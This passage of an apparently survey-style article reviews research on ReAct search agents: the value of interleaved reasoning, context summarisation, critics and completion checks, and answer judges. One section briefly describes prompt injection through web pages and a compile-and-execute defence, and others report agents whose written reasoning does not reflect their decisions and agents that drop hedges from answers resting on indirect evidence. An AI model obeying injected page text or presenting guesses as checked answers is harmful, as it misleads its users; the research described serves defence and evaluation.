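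The case against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Verma and colleagues never ran an action-only agent, and a model that writes all its thoughts first still reasons before it acts. The GPT results are evidence only against spreading the reasoning over the run in ALFWorld. GPT-4's baseline is also strangely low, at 23.3% of games won with ReAct's own prompts, whereas the older PaLM had averaged 57%. All six changes to the thoughts, even reversing the steps, improved GPT-4's score, so perhaps the original prompt suited it badly.

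Claude 3 Opus had the highest baseline, at 56.6%, and fell below it in all six tests of thought placement and content. Some of these drops could be luck, because Claude and GPT-4 played only 60 games per prompt, few enough for chance alone to move a score near 50% by about 13 points either way. Moving Claude's thoughts to the front lowered its score by only four games, which is well within that range, but replacing them with an uninformative phrase lowered it by 16, which is much harder to put down to chance. The content of the thoughts therefore seems to have mattered a good deal for the model that used ReAct best. A result from one model on 60 games can't prove that thoughts help in general, but it is evidence against a general claim that their content hardly matters.

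Little of this applies to web search. In ALFWorld, an agent that has to clean a knife and put it on a countertop can plan every stage in advance, even without knowing where the knife is. A search agent asked when the architect of the Sydney Opera House died can plan to look up the architect and then the year of death, but it can't plan what to do if the first page names two architects or none. Verma and colleagues tested only ALFWorld and say that other kinds of reasoning problem need their own tests. Many current search agents also work without examples in their prompts. They may still do badly on tasks unlike their training data, but this experiment didn't test that.

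### Reasoning between tool calls in newer models

The original ReAct prompt combined two design choices. The model wrote a thought before it acted, and the program kept that thought in the context for the rest of the run. Newer experiments test these choices separately.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent has to move unlocked files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. The agent occasionally receives a message that a particular file's lock has been switched, without being told whether the file is now locked. It can always work this out from the history, but only by combining events from several turns. The researchers counted how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

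Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts. With reasoning before each action, it broke the rule in 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text the program kept. The newer Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 15.2% of attempts without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. In runs of eight turns, also keeping Qwen3-8B's old reasoning changed its violation rate by only half a percentage point, which may be noise. In runs of sixteen turns, keeping the old reasoning cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

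Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the model's reasoning with a row of dots of the same length, and the benefit did not appear. The content of the reasoning mattered here, as it seems to have for Claude in ALFWorld.

Old reasoning can't fully replace new reasoning because it goes out of date. In one test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message that its lock had been switched. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the context and in only 10 without them. With the old notes in the context, fresh reasoning reduced the number of cases from 31 to 21. A search agent could make the same mistake if it wrote early on that a candidate fitted every clue and later found a page that ruled the candidate out.

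*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the original comparison of ReAct with an action-only agent. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems by running code, once with thinking between the steps and once without. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 38.3 with thinking and 15.0 without. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 44.8 with thinking and 43.1 without. The benefit evidently depends on the problem, and none of these problems involved searching the web.

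The gain can also be modest. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a group of agents that solve visual puzzles. One of the agents has a scratchpad for its thoughts. Removing the scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and made the system 32% cheaper to run.

In some tests, thinking didn't help or made performance worse. *ToolSearcher* (2026), on choosing the right tools from a large collection, compared three general-purpose models with their thinking mode on and off and found no overall improvement from thinking. One suggested reason is that extra reasoning can pull the search away from the function the user needs. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus perceive and plan in simulated physical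 environments, but made them significantly worse at tasks that needed precise movements.

The most direct evidence for deep search is about keeping earlier reasoning. The AI company MiniMax (2025) ran its M2 model both with its earlier reasoning left in the context and with it removed.

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning removed | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (deep search) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
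| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| Tau² (customer service) | 64 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.2 | 69.4 |

The 12.6-point gain on BrowseComp is large, but it partly reflects how MiniMax trained M2. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the model learned from trajectories in which reasoning alternates with actions, so a context without the reasoning looks unlike its training data. A different model might lose less when the reasoning is removed. MiniMax also published the figures to persuade developers to send the reasoning back to the model.

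In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks. Deleting the reasoning from every completed step raised the model's average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut the number of tokens by 63%. Security scores rose from 44.2 to 67.4 and web scores from 58.5 to 68.5, while coding scores barely changed.

Wang and colleagues think that old reasoning matters as long as a conclusion is stored nowhere else. In one of their controlled tests, deleting all the reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675. In another, the agent had already saved the relevant code to a file, and deleting the reasoning left the score at 0.759.

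This could also explain much of MiniMax's table. An agent that repairs software leaves its work in files, and M2 gained only 2.2 points on that task from keeping its thoughts. A search agent that rejects a candidate because the dates don't fit may record that decision only in a thought. If the program deletes the thought, the pages remain in the context but the agent has to compare the dates again. Neither study directly tested this explanation on deep search.

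### Whether thoughts explain actions

A thought that improves the next action may not be the reason for that action. Several studies have tested whether it is, and their findings depend on which link in the chain of thoughts and actions they examined.

An agent's written reasoning can change its actions. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agent reasoning from an almost identical history that differed in one file's lock. The agent followed that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found much the same in simple grid worlds. When they inserted the start of the reasoning from a different decision and made the agent act, its action followed the inserted text.

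A model may favor an action before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would call a tool. In some cases, the probe could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning. They then altered the internal activity to push the model toward the other choice, which changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new one.

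*Why2Speak* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a model that decides whether to step into a conversation. Before the reasoning began, a probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.664 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline using only the text scored 0.631, so the probe had found little sign of a decision. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same point scored 0.997. This model seems to decide while it reasons, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues' models had sometimes decided beforehand. A builder can't tell from the text alone whether a model decided before or during its reasoning.

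A thought can also accurately record a decision that makes no sense. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) checked whether agents in a poker simulator did what they had decided, and whether the decision followed from their reasoning. When the agents had to state their decision on a labeled line, it contradicted their action in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" reported contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini, but it often counted an option the agent had mentioned but rejected as the decision.

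The reasoning behind the decisions was less reliable. In one hand, Claude put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the break-even chance at 0.167. It wrote down a rule to raise if its chance of winning was more than 0.05 above break-even, but then it called. Such misapplied rules made up a third of Claude's errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek's. Claude erred on the side of caution in 99.5% of its cases. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An agent that judges answers could make the same kind of mistake by noting that a source contradicts a claim and then approving the claim anyway.

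Verma and colleagues reported that in ALFWorld, GPT-3.5-Instruct's next action after writing a thought was invalid 40% of the time. They didn't report how often actions without a preceding thought were invalid, and an invalid action may follow a bad plan correctly. The figure therefore shows that these agents acted poorly, but not that they ignored their thoughts.

Thoughts are also a poor record of what happened. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a program-repair agent, built on GPT-3.5, that wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed, then wrote in the next round that the bug was still there. The test output is better evidence than the agent's account of it, and so is the page text in a search. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), one agent reads several other agents' runs and combines their findings.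 Hiding the other agents' thoughts from it lowered its average score only slightly.

### When to ask for thoughts

Reasoning after each new observation is still a sensible default for a search agent, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Yao and colleagues' two Wikipedia tests showed gains of about two points, the large recent gains were in file handling and mathematics, and MiniMax's deep search figures concern thoughts from earlier steps. A builder who can switch reasoning off should therefore test both settings, with enough questions to detect a small difference. Sixty tasks, the number in the ALFWorld study of GPT-4 and Claude, are far too few to detect a gain of five points.

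Some steps hardly need a thought. If an agent has just decided to read a long page, it can ask for the second slice without explaining why. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, found that some thoughts support only the next action, while others remain useful for several turns. They used this to train Qwen3.5-9B to think less often. Starting from a successful run, their program removes one thought at a time and measures how much less likely the model finds the actions that followed:

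d = ℓ(action with the thought) − ℓ(action without it)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in the action. The program discards the thought only if d stays below a set limit for the current action and every later one. The model then learns from the shortened runs, and a further round of reinforcement learning teaches it when to stop thinking. Compared with ordinary training, this method cut reasoning tokens by 80.2% on WebShop and 62.0% on DeepSearch, a set of knowledge-heavy questions, with comparable success.

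Cutting down on thoughts without such training seems riskier. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with the baseline Sparse ReAct, also built on Qwen3.5-9B. Sparse ReAct answered 26.0% of the DeepSearch questions and used 2,228 reasoning tokens per run, while ordinary ReAct answered 29.25% and used 1,281. Their trained model answered 35.0% and used 822.

Whether to keep old thoughts depends first on the model. The standard chat format for Qwen3 removes earlier reasoning, while MiniMax tells developers to send it back, so the safest starting point is the format the model's makers recommend. If the thoughts don't all fit in the context, the agent can save its conclusions before the program deletes the reasoning behind them. A short list of rejected candidates, each with the reason and the page that ruled it out, takes up little space and saves the agent from checking them again.

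Agents that judge other agents' work should be tested separately, because more thinking doesn't reliably make them better. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that use tools, GPT-5 mini generally did better at medium reasoning effort than at low, but high effort didn't consistently improve on medium, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking on. At any setting, the judge should put its verdict in a labeled field, because a program that searches its free text may pick up a verdict the judge considered and rejected.

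## How long searches go wrong and how the loop can be changed

An agent that runs for dozens of rounds has many chances to go wrong, and a bad guess in round 2 can spoil every round after it. The common failures, roughly in the order they arise, are finding nothing useful, repeating steps, never dropping an early guess, filling the context with old pages, stopping too soon, and answering from indirect evidence. Researchers have changed the loop to address each one. Several of these changes help weak models more than strong ones, and some make strong models worse.

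### ReAct's errors on HotpotQA

Yao and colleagues randomly picked 50 ReAct runs with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones, and labeled by hand what happened in each. They did the same for chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows the causes of the wrong answers.

| Cause | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Does not search |
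| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the official wording | 29% | 28% |

The last row counts runs where the marking was at fault, not the agent. Without those runs, about two thirds of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors and one third were failed searches. The zero for invented facts covers only failed runs. Among ReAct's correct runs, 6% contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought.

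Yao and colleagues blamed the reasoning errors on the fixed order of thought, action and observation, which left the model less free to structure its reasoning. A failed search also wasted a step and left the model struggling to rethink its approach.

### Finding the evidence and using it

HotpotQA questions largely give away the route to the answer. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Renhang and colleagues (2026) introduced WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions without these hints, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The expected route runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole and her husband Graham. The agent searches a copy of Wikipedia in which the team masked names so that each person on the route can be found only through the previous person's page.

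This lets Song and colleagues see which of the necessary facts an agent reached. If it missed one, they ask the model about that fact directly to check whether it can answer without searching. An agent that took a different route also passes if a second model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. If an agent passes this test but answers wrongly, it had the evidence it needed and used it badly. The table shows results for six of the 25 models.

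| Model | Had enough to answer | Answered correctly | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 8.9 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 72.5% | 21.5% | 6.6 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 9.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 53.5% | 18.5% | 0.0 |

Qwen3-235B collected almost as much information as Grok-4 but answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. A better search tool would therefore hardly help it, though someone looking only at its accuracy would think it needs one.

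The refusal score runs from 0 to 100. It rewards an agent for declining to answer when it lacks evidence and penalizes it for declining when it has enough. Song and colleagues combine it with a similar score for the use of evidence:

generation score = (refusal score + use score) / 2 × share of questions with enough evidence

For GPT-5 this gives (8.9 + 49.6) / 2 × 0.79, or about 23. The last factor stops an agent from scoring well by refusing everything.

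Two further tests show how models fail to use information they already have. In 18% of the cases where GPT-5 had enough to answer, it failed to use a fact that it could state when asked about it alone. In another 33%, it could answer when given only the relevant evidence, but not when the rest of its search was included. Across all the models, failing to use a known fact was the more common problem, by about 10 percentage points on average. The tests used 2025 models limited to 40 tool calls and 32,000 tokens, and current models would presumably do better.

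Two papers seem to disagree about whether agents fail more often at finding evidence or at using it. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes 22.8% of failures to evidence that the agent never retrieved and the other 77.2% to mishandling of what it had. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to poor exploration. Much of the conflict may come from how they classify failures. *Explore Before Committing* assigns each failure to the earliest stage from which the run could not recover. If an agent settles on the wrong person in round 2 and then misreads ten pages about him, that counts as an exploration failure, while *SearchAuditor* could class the same run as mismanaging candidates.

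The mix of causes behind failures also varies with how much an agent searches. The eight agents in *SearchAuditor* made from 5 to 75 tool calls in a typical failed run. Missing evidence explained 29% to 33% of failures for those that searched little and 16% to 19% for those that searched a lot. Builders therefore can't rely on figures from someone else's agent, and should check a sample of their own agent's failed runs to see whether the page with the answer ever appeared.

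### Searches that find nothing useful

A search usually fails because the query is too broad or contains too many clues at once. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of Korean web questions, describes an agent that put clues about an award, an event, a university and a cheering song into one query. The results led the agent to university songs in general, and it answered with a plausible phrase from the wrong university. In a trajectory, this failure looks like a page of results followed by a thought that uses none of them.

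*QREF* (2026) reports that 11 of the 41 runs in which every batch of queries found something useful ended in a correct answer (26.8%), compared with 16 of the 259 runs with at least one useless batch (6.2%). Better queries alone would not close that gap, because hard questions take more searches, which gives an agent more chances for one to fail. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing runs on the same question. Retrieving the right documents still distinguished successful runs from failed ones, but the number of searches did not explain accuracy.

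One remedy is to check each query before it runs. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SRR-Judge*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to rate each step of a search. The model reads the history and the agent's latest thought and action, then rates the step from 1 to 5 for clarity, logic, choice of query, and coverage of the important parts of the question. If the rating doesn't clear a threshold of 4, the model rewrites the thought and action, and the agent continues from the new version.

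In one example, the agent had to identify an artist who was briefly married to a poet. The poet wrote in colloquial language, studied engineering and was born in a September between 1938 and 1941. The agent considered Allen Ginsberg, John Lennon and Sylvia Plath in its thoughts, then proposed searching for "poets born September 1938 to 1941". The judge gave this query 3 out of 5 and changed it to "colloquial poet born September 1938 engineering degree". The new query uses the most distinctive clues but drops three of the four possible birth years.

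| Agent | BrowseComp alone | BrowseComp with SRR-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| QwQ-32B, trained on search runs | 12.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.7% | 17.0% |

The gain was smaller for the trained agent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse. Zhang and colleagues had trained their judge on ratings from DeepSeek-V3.1, so in the last row the judge was correcting the larger model it had learned from. The judge's ratings are also only a moderate guide to success. A run's average rating had a correlation of 0.479 with whether the final answer was right, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the rest comes from things no judge can control, such as what the web returns.

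### Repeated steps

Randomness and a repetition penalty make exact loops like those of the original ReAct agent less likely, but newer agents still repeat themselves. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a run in which the agent was checking whether the film director Sha Meng had once taught alongside a certain actress. In rounds 4 and 5 it sent the same four queries after almost the same thought. In round 6 it noticed that the name Ouyang Ruqiu kept appearing in the material, and it went on to answer correctly.

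Many runs don't recover like this. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* found that useful evidence came early or not at all, and that later rounds mostly returned text the agent had already seen. After the decisive error in a failed run, the agents in *SearchAuditor* made 16.7 more tool calls on average and generated 47.1% of all their tokens.

The program can catch exact repeats without a model. It compares each new call with the earlier ones and, if it finds a match, returns a note saying that the agent has already tried that call. Near-duplicates are harder to handle, because a small change of wording sometimes improves a search.

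*Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with them by telling the agent what its next step should achieve. Before each tool call, a trained model reads the history and writes a rubric, here a short list of weighted criteria. In the conference-venue search described earlier, the rubric might require the price per delegate, since the agent has already found the capacity. The agent proposes an action, and a separate model checks it against each criterion before it runs. If the action meets too few criteria, the agent gets the feedback and one chance to try again.

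To train the rubric writer, Kang and colleagues collected four possible next actions at many points in real runs and had several language models rank them. A new rubric produces its own ranking of the same four actions, and its main reward depends on how well the two agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), reward = (ρ + 1) / 2

Here d is the difference between an action's two ranks, and n is 4. If the rubric's ranking has two neighboring actions swapped and is otherwise correct, Σd² is 2, ρ is 0.8 and the reward is 0.9. A completely reversed ranking earns 0. The reward measures agreement with the models that ranked the actions, not whether a search then found anything.

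Kang and colleagues report that Co-ReAct consistently improved on ReAct on two benchmarks of long, cited answers, but rubrics from an untrained model could mislead the agent and lower its scores. Simpler ways of using more computation helped their smallest agent, Qwen3-8B, little or not at all. Having it criticize its own steps raised its score on one benchmark from 33.2 to 33.7, and choosing the best of four runs lowered its score on the other from 72.8 to 70.1. Co-ReAct needs at least three model calls per step, while ReAct needs one.

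### An early guess that sticks

Sometimes an agent finds a candidate that fits two of five clues and then searches only for that candidate. *K-BrowseComp* calls this candidate capture. The later searches can only confirm the choice, and the agent treats unchecked clues as checked. In one run, the agent settled on the wrong television drama and returned a song from its soundtrack. Candidate capture is visible in the trajectory when every query contains the candidate's name and the thoughts stop mentioning the remaining clues.

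*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marks the individual errors in agents' runs. Missing evidence was the most common error, but runs with it failed less often than runs in which the agent clung to an early candidate, skipped a check or misread a condition. Of the successful runs, 36.9% still contained at least one error.

An agent that never doubts its candidate answer is unlikely to correct itself, so one remedy is to run the search several times. *Explore Before Committing* compares the queries from five independent runs on each question. On BrowseComp, where poor exploration caused most of the failures, the runs also tended to go in more varied directions, while a single run follows only one.

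Song and colleagues built this idea into EvidenceLoop, their modification of ReAct. In each of up to three rounds, three copies of the agent search in parallel, one model extracts what they found, and another merges it into notes for the next round. Every document gets a number, so the agents can work from short notes and still call up the full text. Before accepting an answer, the system must split it into single claims and link each one to a numbered document, and a checking model confirms that the documents support the claims.

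With DeepSeek-R1, EvidenceLoop answered 25.0% of the WebDetective questions correctly, compared with 20.0% for plain ReAct. The gain of ten questions out of 200 could be due to chance, and the system may run nine searches to get it. Its score for using evidence rose from 15.6 to 23.8, while its score for searching fell slightly, so the improvement seems to come from the notes and the checking. The extra starts may have contributed little.

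### A context full of old pages

A ReAct agent keeps everything in its context, so a long search fills it with pages that no longer matter. This leaves the model less room to reason, and an early mistake stays in the context for the rest of the run. When Wu and colleagues ran a small search agent, WebSailor-7B, on BrowseComp, the successful runs generally fit within its 32,000-token context, but many of the failed ones did not. Some of those questions would have been too hard in any case, but the agent ran out of context before it could finish them.

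Wu and colleagues' method, ReSum, and another called IterResearch both replace the full history with something shorter. The difference lies in what the model sees at each step:

```
ReAct:         question + every thought, action and observation so far
ReSum:         the same until the context is nearly full,
               then question + summary, and the history starts again
IterResearch:  question + current report + last action and its result
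```

In ReSum, a separate model writes the summary, which lists the evidence found so far and what is still missing. For a BrowseComp question about how high two species of flea can jump, the summary included the cat flea's figure, 15.5 cm, and listed the dog flea's as missing, so the agent could look for it when it started again.

Wu and colleagues tried this on three sizes of WebSailor without training them for it, and scores rose by an average of 4.5 points across three benchmarks. The quality of the summaries mattered a lot. The largest WebSailor scored 12.8% on BrowseComp with plain ReAct and 12.2% when an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. Training that model to summarize searches raised the score to 16.0%, and using the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the summarizer instead raised it to 18.8%. Keeping only the most recent part of the history, which requires no extra computation,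 lowered the score to 10.3%.

They also tested the stronger Tongyi agent with contexts of different sizes, allowing more tool calls as the context grew.

| Context, in tokens | Tool calls allowed | ReAct on BrowseComp | ReSum on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| 48,000 | 60 | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| 96,000 | 100 | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% |

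Summaries added 6.8 points with the smallest context and 2.3 with the largest. ReAct with a 64,000-token context beat ReSum with a 32,000-token one, so a builder who can give the agent a larger context should try that first. ReSum's successful runs used slightly more resources than ReAct's when Wu and colleagues applied it without training, and typically about twice as many after they trained agents to rely on summaries.

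Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, rebuild the context after every action. In each round the model writes a thought, an updated report and the next action, and the program throws away everything else:

sₜ₊₁ = (q, Mₜ₊₁, aₜ, TRₜ)

Here q is the question, M is the report, a is the last action and TR is what the tool returned. The context stays about the same size however long the search lasts. Used only as a prompting method, this approach beat ReAct on BrowseComp by 12.7 points with OpenAI's o3 and by 19.2 with DeepSeek-V3.1. Chen, Qiao and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter agents on the same data, one in this style and one in the ordinary style. The agent trained in this style scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, while the ordinary one scored 25.4% despite having a larger context.

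This design allows up to 2,048 rounds. On 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from a few percent with a limit of two rounds to between 42% and 50% with 2,048 (the paper's abstract and results section give different figures). The agent used only 80 rounds on average, and most of the improvement came between limits of 16 and 128.

However, the model has to write a new report each time. Chen, Qiao and colleagues don't compare token use with ReAct's, but Wu and colleagues measured a similar method, MEM1, which also updates its memory at every step. After training, MEM1 used nearly three times as many tokens as ReSum and scored 1.2 points higher on BrowseComp.

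Both methods delete old reasoning, which lowered the performance of MiniMax's model on BrowseComp, but they save the agent's conclusions first. The agent may then treat a mistake in the summary as fact. In the Sha Meng run, the agent read the summary, decided that it needed no further checks, and answered. It was right, but it no longer had the pages it would have needed to check its answer. EvidenceLoop's numbered documents avoid this problem with little overhead.

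### Stopping too soon

*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark for scientific search, includes a task about the link between mutations in the RNLS gene and amyloid deposits in the brain. The agent made one sensible search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, and concluded that no evidence of a link existed. It could have tried another word for the condition or looked in a catalog of genetic studies.

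The opposite case, in which the agent stops because it has a plausible answer, is probably harder to spot. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, argue that the cause lies in the loop itself, because the model that does the task also decides when the task is finished. They split the work among three separately prompted models:

```
while not finished and steps < LIMIT:
    intent, command = brain(state, part of the history)
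    if critic(state, intent, command) rejects the command:
        state = state + feedback         # nothing runs
    else:
        result = run(command)
        state, finished = context_manager(state, intent, command, result)
    steps = steps + 1
```

The Brain works as in ReAct. The Critic blocks commands that are invalid or break the rules of the task, but it doesn't judge strategy. After every command that runs, the Context Manager rewrites the state, a short record of what the tools have shown. The state leaves out claims that come only from the Brain's reasoning. The run can end in success only when the Context Manager confirms that the state supports the answer.

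The table gives accuracy on the 165 public GAIA questions and the average cost of a run.

| Brain | ReAct | DeReAct | Cost of ReAct | Cost of DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | $0.02 | $3.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | $0.57 | $5.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | $1.70 | $4.85 |

Only Qwen's gain is too large to be explained by chance. Most of it comes from the Context Manager, which alone added 4.9 points, while the Critic alone added 0.7. With Opus, the Critic alone lowered the score by 2.2 points.

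The costs are a strong reason not to use DeReAct to make up for a weak model. Claude Sonnet with plain ReAct is more accurate than Qwen with DeReAct and costs less than a sixth as much. Claude Opus with plain ReAct beats Sonnet with DeReAct for a third of the price. A small number of very long runs inflate these average costs, since Vohra and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and at least one Qwen run in twenty used them all. A lower limit would reduce the averages, but the stronger model is still cheaper in a typical run.

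The Context Manager has to be capable enough to supervise the model it is paired with. When Vohra and colleagues used the small Claude Haiku 4.5 as the Context Manager for Opus, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. Haiku rejected 82% to 96% of the final answers Opus proposed, compared with 39% to 56% when Opus supervised itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 had much the same problem under SRR-Judge.

### Answering on indirect evidence

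An agent can search for a long time and still give an answer that its evidence suggests but doesn't confirm. For example, it may find a person with the right profession and birthplace and assume that they also won the prize mentioned in the question. The agent often hedges in its final thought with a word such as "likely", then leaves the hedge out of its answer.

Vohra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge Opus 4.5's GAIA runs without telling it which answers were correct. With plain ReAct, the agent had complete evidence in 61.3% of its runs and admitted to guessing in 21.0%. With DeReAct, the figures were 69.7% and 15.1%. Among runs with wrong answers, the share in which the agent admitted to guessing fell from 47.0% to 32.0%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a single model from the same family as the agent made all the judgments.

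With DeReAct, Opus had better evidence but was not noticeably more accurate, partly because guesses are sometimes right. More than a fifth of plain ReAct's correct answers lacked complete evidence or did not meet every condition in the question. These answers get full marks on GAIA, but a person who has to act on one can't tell it from an answer the agent had checked.

An agent that can't find the evidence should say so, but few do. GPT-5's refusal score on WebDetective was 8.9. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best score, 54.0, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly. EvidenceLoop is supposed to refuse when its checks fail, yet its refusal score was slightly lower than plain ReAct's. DeReAct has no option to refuse in its main loop, so a run that never passes the Context Manager's check continues until it reaches the step limit. A builder who adds a completion check should also let the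 agent end a run by reporting what it could not establish.

### Writing the program in advance

With all these changes, the model still chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that web agents should abandon this loop by default, mainly for security reasons. A web page may contain text from sellers, reviewers or advertisers, and some of it may be written to give the agent instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A ReAct agent reads that text just before it decides what to do next.

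In their compile-and-execute design, a model writes a complete program from the user's request and a description of the available tools, before it has seen any page. Ordinary software then runs the program. Where a step requires understanding text, the program can call a language model that has no tools and can only return a value of a fixed type. The Opera House question would fit this design:

```
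page      = search("Sydney Opera House")
architect = extract(page, "name of the architect")
listed    = extract(page, "year of World Heritage listing")
page      = search(architect)
died      = extract(page, "year of death")
return "yes" if died > listed else "no"
```

A malicious page could still make "extract" return the wrong year, but it could not make the program open the user's email. The program also removes the need to plan again at every step, and someone can inspect it before it runs.

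Piet and colleagues reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They judged that 81% need no language model once the program exists, that the other 19% need one only to interpret text, and that none requires a new plan halfway through. Six people labeled the tasks by reading them, and no agent carried them out, so there are no success rates or costs to compare with ReAct's. The labels also assume that every site offers a complete set of functions for programs to call, but the forum's own set covers only 33% of its 129 tasks.

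Searching and opening a page are simple enough to call from a program. The main obstacle for a search agent is that the program has to be written without knowing what the pages will say. The program above, for example, has no step for handling a first page that names two architects. Piet and colleagues accept that open-ended exploration still needs a reactive loop. Most deep search is open-ended. Their design suits searches whose steps are known in advance, such as looking up the same three facts about each of 200 companies.

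### Where plain ReAct is enough

Plain ReAct is hard to beat when the whole search fits into the context. Wu and colleagues left several easier benchmarks out of their tests of ReSum because ReAct suits those benchmarks better. Training can also make up for much of what a simpler loop lacks. IterResearch's trained agent scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, while the Tongyi agent, about the same size, scored 42.2% with plain ReAct and a context of 128,000 tokens.

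Adding parts to the loop helps less when the model is strong. DeReAct barely improved accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, and SRR-Judge made even DeepSeek-V3.1 perform worse. Better models have appeared since, so adding a supervisor to one of them will probably improve accuracy only slightly, and may reduce it if the supervisor is weaker than the model it supervises.

The exception is managing the context, which gave o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the largest gains of any change described here. The gap of nearly ten points between Qwen3.5's two BrowseComp scores suggests that it still helps newer models. Summaries are worth paying for if an agent's failed runs regularly hit the context limit, but if those runs end well short of it, summaries will do nothing and the money is better spent on a stronger model.

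A completion check can be worthwhile even when it doesn't raise accuracy. Someone who wants a quick answer to an easily checked question has little reason to pay nearly three times as much for better evidence. The evidence matters more when the agent is judging someone else's answer, because an agent that guessed correctly would be approving or rejecting a claim that nobody had checked.

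## Choosing a judge by what it can check

Suppose a search agent says that the architect of the Sydney Opera House lived to see the building become a World Heritage Site, and cites a page about the 2007 listing. A judge with a stored answer would compare the agent's answer to it. A fixed-context judge would read the agent's answer and decide whether it seems right. A citation checker would open the cited page to confirm the year. A search-and-judge evaluator would also look up when the architect, Jørn Utzon, died, because the agent gave no source for that. These four judges miss different errors because they use different evidence.

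### Matching against a known answer

On a benchmark such as BrowseComp, the prompt determines how strictly the judge compares a response with the stored answer. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), the judge first extracts one final answer from the response and records "None" if it can't find one. The judge in *ToolSmith* (2026) accepts a report that contains the correct answer anywhere, as long as the report doesn't contradict it. A report that discusses five candidate answers without choosing one would fail under the *EG-GRPO* prompt but might pass under the *ToolSmith* prompt.

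Matching takes one short model call per answer, so most of the work is in writing the questions. Each question in *K-BrowseComp* must have a short, unique answer that won't change over time, which rules out much of what people ask a search agent. The stored answers can also be wrong. *FineVerify* (2026) lists 10 faulty items in a 200-question subset of BrowseComp-Plus. In some, the question, answer or evidence was inconsistent, and in others more than one answer fitted. These items make up 5% of the subset, which is more than the difference in score between many leading agents.

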